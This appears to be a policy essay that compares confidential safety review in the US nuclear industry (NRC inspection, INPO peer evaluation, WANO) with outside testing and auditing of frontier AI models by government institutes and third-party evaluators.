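# Confidential Safety Review in Nuclear Power as a Model for Frontier AI

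## What confidential safety review is and who carries it out

In a confidential safety review, people examine a hazardous technology using material that the public can't see, and they may not publish everything they find. Nuclear power has relied on such reviews for decades. Government inspectors work inside reactor sites, and engineers from other utilities visit a plant, watch its staff at work and write a report that stays within the industry. The companies that build the most capable AI models have started to let outsiders review their work on similar terms. Government institutes test some models before release, and private organisations examine a company's systems and safety claims by agreement with the company. In both fields, everyone else has to decide how far to trust the reviewers' conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

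Nuclear safety review has always been partly public, and a comparison with AI that ignores this will be misleading. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, publishes its staff's safety evaluation of each plant that seeks an operating licence, and panels of its judges hold public hearings on contested points. Operators must file public reports with the agency on shutdowns and other significant events. These details come from *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examines the NRC's dealings with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the utilities' own safety body. INPO's reports are confidential, and they were added to a system of public review that already existed.

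### Three kinds of reviewer

The reviewer may be a regulator, a body of industry peers or an outside evaluator. The company's reason for granting access is the useful way to distinguish them, since all three might sit in the same control room and read the same maintenance log.

A regulator has access because the law requires the company to admit it, and it can punish the company for what it finds. Peer reviewers have access because the company has joined an association whose members inspect one another. They can pressure the company by embarrassing it in front of people whose opinion matters and, as a last resort, by ending its membership. An outside evaluator has access because the company hired it or agreed to admit it. The agreement limits what the evaluator can see, and unless a rule prevents this, the company can choose a different evaluator next time.

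### The nuclear bodies

The NRC regulates nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It writes safety rules, grants licences, inspects plants, issues notices of violation and imposes fines. Its resident inspectors each work full time at one site. The licensee, the company that holds the licence, still has primary responsibility for safety.

The private layer followed the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. President Carter appointed the mathematician John Kemeny to lead an inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission. It concluded, among other things, that rules had taken the place of thought. In the report section titled *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), it wrote that the agency's "vast body of regulations" tended to focus the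 industry's attention narrowly on meeting them.

The commission wanted the government to prescribe strict standards. It also warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety", and concluded that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". In practice this meant an industry programme that set standards for management and operating procedures, with independent evaluations of how plants met them, plus a system for collecting and sharing operating experience from every plant.

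The utilities had already founded INPO when that report came out, and the recommendation names the "recently created" institute as one possible vehicle for the programme. INPO is a non-profit corporation, and chief executives of its member utilities sit on its board. It described itself at length in a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member, and there are currently 22. The budget is about $110 million, mostly from dues, and about 375 people work there, some on loan from utilities.

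INPO periodically sends teams that include staff from other utilities to judge plants against standards that go beyond what the NRC requires. It has no legal authority over utilities, and GAO described it as a catalyst for peer pressure. Utilities accept this because they think a serious accident at one company's reactor could turn the public and the government against all reactors, which gives each company a selfish interest in how well the others run theirs.

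Some companies feel that interest less than others. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, E&E News, 2026) reported that several reactor startups were reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, one had signed up to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first of the new reactor companies to become a member, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. INPO covers the whole existing fleet because the utilities chose to join, and newcomers can decline.

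The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is INPO's international counterpart. The 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, showed operators elsewhere that an accident in another country, under another political system, affected them too. They founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Its first peer review was in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary, and it now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors. Many of its programmes copy INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, and INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta. In the same article, the head of the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, praised WANO's "largely unpublicized" work as a foundation stone of the industry.

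### The AI bodies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the best. It defines a developer as a company that either trains such models from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a developer under this definition.

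Two government institutes test these models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and works under agreements with individual developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation in the science and technology department. AISI had tested leading models for two years before it published its first overview of the results, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025).

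CAISI and AISI are government bodies, but judged by why companies give them access, they look more like state-backed outside evaluators than like the NRC. CAISI gets access by agreement and cannot refuse anyone a licence, and AISI's stated job is to inform governments.

The remaining group is third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models and belong to neither the developer nor the government. Bills in the United States would license some evaluators as independent verification organisations, but for now the terms of their work are mostly private. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, under which developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the evaluator may publish. They propose a more rigorous practice called frontier AI auditing, in which outsiders with deep and secure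 access check a developer's safety claims and measure its practices against agreed standards. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo, so they have some stake in the proposal, but their account of present practice is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on their own field.

### Why developers keep things back

Developers keep some information secret, such as how they trained a model, because it would be very valuable to competitors. Other information is dangerous to publish. A precise account of a model's safeguards helps people who want to break them, and a test showing that a model can assist with a biological weapon produces text that nobody should post online. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for this reason.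 Outsiders also need permission to test models that a company runs only in-house, or offers only to chosen customers with fewer restrictions.

Published safety reports often leave out important details. A reader of a company's report may not learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened an awkward result. A confidential channel is appealing because a few competent people can see everything relevant without revealing secrets, and everyone else gets a conclusion from someone other than the company.

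INPO's main argument for secrecy is that plant staff talk frankly to visiting engineers because they trust that the information "will be used privately and constructively". AI developers could say the same about their own staff. Protecting that candour means keeping the whole report closed, above all any embarrassing conclusion. If the aim is instead to prevent misuse, only the technical detail has to stay closed, and the conclusion can mostly be published. Brundage and colleagues accordingly suggest a summary or redacted version for the public and the full text for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. An AI company that adopts the nuclear industry's secrecy should have to explain whether it is doing so to protect candour or to prevent misuse.

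### What a closed channel needs

Five things largely decide whether such a channel does any good: access, competence, confidentiality, correction and an outside check.

Access covers which documents, staff, systems and models reviewers can reach, and who decides this. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. This is deep access to the model, but it doesn't help a reviewer find out whether the company's managers overrule their safety staff, which would require internal records and interviews.

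Competent reviewers are hard to find because the people who understand a technology best tend to work for the companies that own it. INPO therefore borrows people from those companies. About a third of its technical staff are on loan or liaison assignments, and it expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These reviewers know what a well-run plant looks like, but they return to employers that will also be reviewed, which might make them more careful or more lenient.

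Confidentiality rules determine who may read what, and they can cover the test itself as well as its findings. The NRC's regulations are public, so a plant's neighbours can at least look up the rules it must follow. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier AI models. The next month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

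Correcting faults matters as much as finding them. The NRC can order a repair. If a utility leaves a problem unfixed, INPO can raise it with the chief executive, then with the board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. In AI, correction so far relies on developers' goodwill, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". This sometimes works. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which developers then addressed before release.

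An outside check lets someone who is not part of the channel find out whether it works. GAO's review is a fair example. Two members of Congress worried that the NRC was letting INPO do the NRC's job. The auditors went through the NRC's files of INPO documents and interviewed officials at both bodies. They found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. They did find that the NRC had sometimes dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the plants in private, which neither body had a strong reason to volunteer.

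### Three views of what such a channel can do

One view is that good confidential review can largely replace public scrutiny. Its supporters argue that expert insiders see more than any outsider could, that people speak to them honestly, and that most of the public could not interpret the raw evidence. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by saying that the industry's safety culture is very strong. Because the NRC publishes its inspection reports and INPO does not, each inspection the NRC drops shifts a little of the oversight from public to confidential review. Supporters can point to decades without another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, but it is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because the same plants had federal inspectors on site throughout.

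Others hold that a private channel can do this only with legal power behind it. The Kemeny Commission paired self-policing with strict government standards, and a utility that ignores INPO still has to answer to the NRC. In AI, Brundage and colleagues come close to this position, saying that auditing complements regulation rather than replacing it and needs meaningful standards that companies have strong incentives to meet.

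On the third view, confidential review can usefully supplement public scrutiny but never replace it, whatever powers the reviewer has. GAO applied this view to a narrow point when it recommended that the NRC publish its safety notices even when INPO had already given the industry the same information. The public would then learn what the plants already knew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar concern about people accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

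A regulator could have every power the NRC has and publish nothing. Someone who thinks legal backing is enough could accept this, provided the regulator was competent and used its powers. Someone who holds the third view would object that people living near the plant had no way of telling whether the regulator met those conditions.

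## How a nuclear regulator reviews and inspects a plant

A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a civilian power reactor in the United States, and most of what it submits to the agency goes into a public file. The NRC withholds trade secrets, security details and some working papers. Inspection of a running plant is harder for outsiders to follow, because much of it consists of what NRC staff see on site each day.

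### From application to licence

A company can get a licence in two main ways. In the older procedure, it obtains a construction permit, builds the plant and then applies for an operating licence. Since 1989 it has also been able to get one combined licence before building, in which case the NRC sets criteria in advance and later checks the finished plant against them. According to the NRC, all but two of the country's 94 operating reactors were licensed under the older procedure.

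Either way, the company submits a safety analysis report that describes the site and the design and analyzes a range of possible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe or a loss of outside power. The NRC's reviewers read the whole report, and the public can read everything except the withheld passages.

NRC reviewers work from a manual called the Standard Review Plan, which lists what to check in each part of a plant and the criteria for accepting it. An applicant may depart from these criteria if it can justify doing so. The manual is public, so outsiders can look up the criteria the NRC had already set when a given company applied.

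When something in the report is unclear, staff send the company a written request for additional information. Both the question and the answer go into the public file, again without the trade secrets, so anyone following the application can see where the reviewers had doubts.

Audits are the most private part of the review. Staff examine the company's underlying calculations, at its offices or in an online reading room that it controls, and question the engineers who did them. The company usually keeps the documents, and the public gets a summary of the audit. If staff want to base a safety finding on something they saw, the company must formally submit it, so the licence doesn't depend on documents the government never kept. The audit mostly helps staff decide what to request.

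The staff then publish a safety evaluation explaining, topic by topic, why they think the design meets the rules. They sometimes run their own computer models of an accident to check the company's results. Drafts and most internal arguments stay inside the agency.

The commissioners also get a second opinion from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts independent of the staff. It meets mostly in public but closes meetings to discuss proprietary or security matters. The committee can only advise. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the committee found in 1956 that there was too little information to conclude that Fermi 1, a novel sodium-cooled reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, granted the construction permit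 anyway. A fault in the sodium circulation later melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law and required it to publish its reports on licence applications, so the public can see when the commissioners overrule it.

People with a stake in the outcome, such as neighbours, can ask for a hearing on specific objections, which the NRC calls contentions. Usually three judges preside, one lawyer and two technical experts, and the NRC's own staff are nearly always a party. The proceedings are largely public, and challengers can sometimes read withheld documents if they agree to keep them secret. The law also requires a hearing on a new reactor even when nobody objects. In this "mandatory" hearing, the commissioners themselves examine the staff's review, and since 2024 they have done so in writing.

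### Inspectors on site

The government began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants as a trial in 1974. There were 20 of them in 1978, and after Three Mile Island the NRC sped up the program until it covered every operating plant in 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each site now has at least two resident inspectors. The country's 94 reactors are at a little over fifty sites, which implies a hundred or more inspectors in total.

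On an ordinary day, according to the NRC, its resident inspectors visit the control room, go through the operators' logbook and watch the operators at work. NRC regulations give them the same access to the plant as a regular employee. The company must provide their office and may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit to inspect areas such as fire protection, security and engineering design.

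Until 2000 the NRC had trouble using its inspections to judge plants consistently. Utilities complained that ratings depended on who inspected the plant. In a study that several utilities commissioned in 1994, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution by the NRC for not going along with its requests. Federal auditors made the opposite complaint in 1997, that the agency tolerated declining plants. The next year Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it changed its methods. Longstreth and colleagues note that both the industry's lobby group and a prominent nuclear critic later praised the system that replaced the old ratings.

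That replacement is the Reactor Oversight Process. An inspector who finds that a company has fallen short decides whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, it becomes a finding, and staff give it a colour according to how much it matters for safety. For many reactor faults they estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the core:

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
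|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The great majority of findings are Green. Companies also report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and these get colours as well. The NRC uses the findings and indicators to place each reactor in one of five columns, from normal performance to unacceptable. A reactor that moves to a worse column gets extra inspections and more attention from senior officials. In July 2025, 92 reactors were in the best column, two were in the next and none were in the other three. The NRC posts findings, indicators and assessment letters on its website and holds a public meeting about each plant every year.

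The company must report the most urgent events by phone within an hour, and a written report on a significant event normally follows within 60 days. NRC analysts search the written reports and the inspection reports for precursors, which are near misses in which the chance of core damage reached or rose by at least one in a million. They counted 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. However, precursors involving failures of emergency diesel generators rose to 16 in three years, matching the highest three-year total on record.

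### Powers, staff and money

Besides issuing notices of violation and fines, the NRC can demand information, order changes, or suspend or revoke a licence, and its orders can take effect immediately if safety requires it. The maximum fine in 2025 was $372,240 per violation per day. A large reactor sells roughly a million dollars' worth of electricity a day at $40 a megawatt-hour, so an order to shut down is the heavier penalty. Interfering with an inspector is a crime.

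These powers would be of little use if the staff didn't understand the engineering. The NRC has its own research office and maintains a risk model of every plant, which it can use to test a company's claim that a fault was harmless. Even here it isn't fully independent, because some of the equipment failure data in those models comes from an industry programme that INPO manages.

Companies pay for most of this work. In 1990 Congress told the NRC to recover at least 90% of its budget from fees, although Congress has since exempted some of the agency's work and lowered the rate for developers of advanced reactors. The fees are compulsory and a utility cannot choose another regulator, which limits the influence companies gain by funding the NRC. The Domenici episode suggests that they are more likely to influence the agency through Congress.

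The White House also puts pressure on the NRC. Five commissioners run the agency for fixed terms, and the law lets a president remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in 2025. He also brought the NRC's new rules under White House review. Longstreth and colleagues report that, as a result, the agency can no longer show draft rules to the public before it formally proposes them.

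### Faster licensing

In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". He told it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, lighten its oversight of running plants and cut staff outside reactor licensing. The NRC must also decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and licence renewals within a year, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress had already pushed in the same direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which had strong bipartisan support. More than 25 new rules have followed or are in preparation. The largest is a 553-page proposal to rework licensing as a whole (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

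The NRC's rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedures for the mandatory hearing in May 2026. In June, according to Exchange Monitor (2026), the NRC moved that hearing from the end of the staff's review to an early stage, when it expects public input to be most useful. Longstreth and colleagues would abolish the mandatory hearing because, they argue, it adds time and doesn't help the public take part. They have a point, since no outsider is contesting anything. But the hearing was originally meant to check the staff's finished work, and an early hearing can't do that.

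Contested hearings matter more to outsiders. In October the NRC finalised a rule meant to cut most of them from what was often several years to about one year, and the simplest to six months. Each hearing will start as soon as possible after the judges admit an objection, and will no longer wait for staff to finish their technical review. The rule was due to take effect around early December 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), Newsroom America's reprint of the agency's announcement. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the rule preserves public participation, and it does preserve the right to a hearing. But a neighbour who gets an early hearing may have to argue the case before the staff have published their safety evaluation, the document most likely to show where the weak points are.

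The advisory committee is also set to do less. Under a rule that the NRC announced on 12 November, it will concentrate on matters important to safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the rule. Longstreth and colleagues report that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit group, interviewed regulators and current and former committee members before the rule appeared. It concluded that the committee's reviews of conventional reactors were too long and generally not useful, but that its reviews of new designs were valuable. A modern Fermi 1 would presumably still get a committee review. The risk is that a design that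 looks familiar but isn't will not get one, so much depends on who decides which designs are novel.

An October rule also lets applicants support a commercial application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has sponsored. They must point out differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

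There is a serious case for speed, because delay raises the cost of a low-carbon source of power. The NRC has shown that it can work faster, finishing its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. However, it did this before it changed the rules on contested hearings or narrowed the committee's role, so the example doesn't show that either change was necessary. History suggests that understaffing is a more likely cause of delay. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970, during a decade when the caseload grew sixfold but the staff grew by only half. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation exists to promote energy innovation, want quicker licensing but warn against sweeping change. They report that the NRC lost over 10% of its workforce in the first year of Trump's second term,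 just as it expected a surge of applications. They also worry that start-ups have reason to take larger risks when they face bankruptcy unless they can get a demonstration reactor running.

### Fewer inspection hours and fewer written findings

The regulator's staff have proposed fewer inspection hours for plants already running. Their plan, which King (2026) put to the commissioners in February in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, would cut routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year (about one person's working year) to 1,245. Emergency preparedness inspection would lose 56% of its hours and security inspection 48%. At least two resident inspectors would stay at each site and take over some work from regional specialists.

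King's main argument was that plants have improved a great deal while inspection has hardly decreased. Precursors have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and unplanned shutdowns have roughly halved. These are better evidence than a fall in inspection findings, because they depend less on how hard inspectors look. But the improvement happened under the old level of inspection, and nobody knows how much of it was due to inspection. King conceded that the data could not show exactly how many hours of inspection are enough, and listed several drawbacks, including that inspectors might miss hidden faults or take longer to notice that a plant is declining.

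In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell approved most of the plan but disputed parts of the reasoning. He pointed out that inspection peaked near 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012 rather than staying roughly constant. He also objected to scrapping a team inspection that checks whether each company finds and fixes its own problems. King had noted that this inspection had produced no findings above Green in ten years. Crowell replied that it was meant to keep serious problems from developing by checking that the company's own system worked.

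The commissioners approved the plan with changes on 25 March, and Herrera (2026) passed those changes on to the staff in *Staff Requirements*. The commissioners kept the team inspection Crowell had defended, but every three years instead of two, with a smaller team and a narrower scope. They also set a 175-hour engineering inspection at every three years. The staff had wanted it every year, as King proposed, and Crowell had asked that it not be made less frequent without a thorough review of how well it worked. By simple arithmetic, these changes bring the total nearer to 1,160 hours than 1,245, although NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives the cut as 38%. In April the commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led security drills by 2028. Companies will run the drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul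 of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

A less conspicuous change, to what inspectors write down, is harder to defend than the reduction in hours. Under the new test, a problem generally counts as more than minor only if it had some actual impact, such as disabling a safety system. A fault that only reduces a safety margin will usually be minor. The company must still fix it, but it won't appear in the public inspection report. Crowell noted that an unknown share of the problems that inspectors used to publish will now appear only in the company's own records. He supported the new test anyway, because inspectors had never applied the old one consistently. King expected fewer published findings and acknowledged that this might reduce outside confidence in the programme. At least one staff member formally dissented, and the NRC has not published the dissent.

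The commissioners can restore the hours if cutting them turns out to be a mistake. But outsiders will find it harder to tell, because small faults at a plant were one of the few early signs they could see. They will have to rely on the NRC to notice, and in 2025 the NRC suspended parts of its yearly self-assessment of the oversight programme to free staff for work under the ADVANCE Act.

Crowell also reminded his colleagues that Three Mile Island had shown the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. The commissioners nonetheless directed the staff to retrain regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". The staff are to assess the new inspection programme by December 2028 and then consider whether the NRC's agreement with INPO needs updating. Crowell thinks INPO's evaluations complement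 federal inspection and should not replace it.

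## How nuclear operators evaluate one another in private

INPO's standards go beyond federal rules, so its evaluators can criticise a plant that has broken none of those rules. For example, federal limits allow a few of the thin metal tubes that hold reactor fuel to leak. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), in 2005 the utilities set themselves a goal of no leaks, so a plant with a small, legal leak falls short.

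INPO's standards are called "performance objectives and criteria". They cover 15 areas of a plant's work, and INPO writes them with the utilities it evaluates. Ellis (2015), a retired admiral who used to run INPO, compared this to an "open book quiz" in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* and listed it among the things that make the system work.

### One evaluation from start to finish

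The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. It described INPO inspection teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for a single visit and had to come from a utility other than the one being inspected.

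The evaluation team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent, two weeks at the site, a week writing up its findings, and perhaps another going through them with INPO's president. At the plant, the team members watched people work and put the operating crew through emergencies in a control-room simulator. They also tried to see the plant under strain, for example during a refuelling shutdown. They gave much of their attention to managers and to whether staff noticed and fixed their own mistakes.

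When the team finds a large enough gap between the plant and the standard, it writes an "area for improvement" that describes the gap and its causes. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, described this step to Gallier in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The utility replies with specific commitments, which go into the final report, and the next team checks whether the fixes worked.

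The visit leads to a meeting with the utility's chief executive. Besides the written findings, the team often passes on comments that INPO calls subjective and "more intuitive", in the hope of catching a problem before it affects the plant. I think this is the best argument for a private channel. An INPO team leader who suspects that a plant manager has stopped listening can tell the manager's boss, while an NRC inspector with the same suspicion has no violation to cite. But if the boss does nothing, hardly anyone else will know that there was a warning.

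INPO has since made some visits much smaller. According to its chapter of the NRC's 2026 national report, American plants now alternate between a full review under WANO's name, with 18 to 25 people, and a shorter visit two years later. The shorter visit has a basic team of four, and INPO adds more people if the plant's record is worrying. INPO also relies more on data between visits. One employee monitors about six plants and sends each plant's managers a summary twice a quarter.

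INPO made this change in 2021 partly because plants were performing better, and King gave the same main reason for proposing fewer federal inspection hours in 2026. Each cut is defensible alone, but together they mean that plants with good reputations now get less attention from both INPO and federal inspectors, and complacent plants tend to have good reputations.

### Grades, peer pressure and insurance

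INPO also rates each plant on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5, at which "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". The scale grew out of the overall judgments INPO started giving chief executives about their plants in 1983.

The chief executive hears the plant's grade privately, at the meeting that ends the visit. The other chief executives hear it at a conference that INPO usually holds in November. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and reads out every site's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1. One former chief nuclear officer compared this honour to an Academy Award.

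Claims Journal reported in 2010 that Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, considered INPO far more serious than any other organisation he was involved with. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said. He also said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal units.

Around that time about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. No site since the late 1980s had received a 5, which would lead to a shutdown. INPO says the number of good grades has stayed steady because it has kept raising the standard as plants have improved. That may well be true, but a body whose members pay for it and sit on its board would also be tempted to grade kindly, and outsiders cannot compare the grades with what evaluators saw.

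Utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures them against damage to their own plants, decontamination costs and interruptions to power production. NEIL's staff may look at INPO's ratings, and NEIL charges well-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would get equivalent oversight. No utility had left when the oil spill commission reported, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling coverage for any that did. Because federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, a company with a running reactor would find it very hard to leave INPO.

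GAO found in 1991 that NEIL, which covers the utilities' own losses, received INPO's evaluation reports. The liability insurers, which cover harm to the public, did not.

If a plant keeps doing badly, INPO can put it in a "special focus" category, in which a board of INPO and industry executives regularly reviews its progress. The utility's leaders may also have to appear before INPO's own board. INPO's last resort was to suspend a member, which it had never done as of 2007.

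### Turning one plant's event into a warning for all

About 18 months before Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure. A shift supervisor worked out what was happening and prevented damage to the reactor. Nobody told the rest of the industry, so the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that they only had to isolate a stuck-open valve. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear regulation, uses this story to explain the problem INPO fixed.

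Plants send accounts of their equipment failures and mistakes to INPO through its Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, or SEE-IN. INPO's analysts pick out the events that could happen elsewhere and send a report on them to every member. For the most serious events, the report includes recommendations that members must act on, and evaluators check at the next visit that they have. By 2007, American plants were submitting more than 2,000 accounts a year, or 30 to 40 per site. During one evaluation, a team reviewing such recommendations found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically.

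Private reports can reach operators more quickly than public ones. In June 1989, poor water drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew trying to clear the fault put a cable in the wrong place. Two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the utility shut the reactor down. INPO sent out its report on 27 September. NRC staff didn't identify a need for their own notice until December, according to GAO, and then dropped the idea because the industry already knew about the problem.

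INPO now runs this work as its Operating Experience Program. Members have six INPO business days to share a first account of the most urgent events and 90 days to complete an account of an ordinary event. INPO ranks its own reports on four levels, and members must act on the recommendations in the top two.

Sharing event reports is easier for a company than accepting a grade, because the plant that had the accident suffers only some embarrassment from sharing its report, and all the others learn from it without giving anything up. This is probably the easiest part of INPO's work for other industries to copy.

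### WANO's reviews

WANO's peer reviews follow much the same method, with engineers from other countries on the team. At American plants, these reviews used to replace INPO's evaluation about once every six years, and they are now the main review. WANO and INPO publish a common set of standards, so a team in South Africa judges a plant by the same criteria as a team in Illinois.

INPO and WANO have very different means of pressing a plant to improve. INPO deals with companies in one country that share a regulator and an insurer and whose chief executives all know each other, whereas WANO's members answer to dozens of governments. Foreign plants in WANO's Atlanta region follow INPO's policy on weak performers voluntarily. Politics is also an obstacle. Place told Gallier that several utilities had moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

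### Why companies agree to this

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known account of the shared interest behind INPO. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident changed their minds, and INPO gave careful operators a way to find careless ones and make them improve.

The law adds to this shared interest. The Price-Anderson Act limits what reactor owners must pay after an accident, but it requires all of them to contribute to the compensation once damage exceeds the responsible company's own liability insurance. Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

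A shared fate gives good operators a reason to police bad ones, but it gives a bad operator much less reason to change, because that company pays the whole cost of its improvements while every other company gets part of the benefit. The meeting of chief executives and the insurance premiums matter because they penalise a company for its own weak performance. Rees also recognised that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's backing.

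Ellis gave other reasons why the model is hard to copy. The utilities had been through a single crisis that transformed the industry. They mostly served separate regions, so they competed little, and they used nearly identical technology with no trade secrets to protect. Oil companies differ on several of these points, and it is far from obvious that AI developers would believe an accident at one company threatened them all.

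### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness owes much to the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric ran. INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems there in December 1984. A year later they found that the company's performance was still declining, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". These last details come from the *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group.

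The NRC was also critical of the company, which it had fined three times in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors. In June 1986 it concluded that effective management involvement in improving operations "was not evident". Criticism from both bodies did not fix the problems, and some employees were sleeping on the job. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because control room operators had been inattentive on duty and managers had failed to identify and correct the problem, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

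Accounts differ on how much credit INPO deserves for the shutdown. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted it. But in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the NRC's commissioners that the order followed information the agency's own investigators had validated. Stello's version seems safer to rely on because he was the NRC's most senior staff official and was writing the year after the order.

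INPO clearly influenced what happened next. The NRC thought Philadelphia Electric's first response to the order didn't acknowledge how deep the problems went. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the company about the plant's "serious performance problems". The company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and commented that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988). He resigned on 3 February. By April the company had produced a plan, including a reorganisation, that the NRC considered comprehensive.

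The dates suggest that INPO had less power to bring down a utility's leaders than people in the industry concluded. INPO complained for more than two years without getting the changes it wanted. It succeeded after the government had closed the plant, which was also costing the company money. By then, state officials were objecting to the company's attempt to charge customers for replacement power (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1987).

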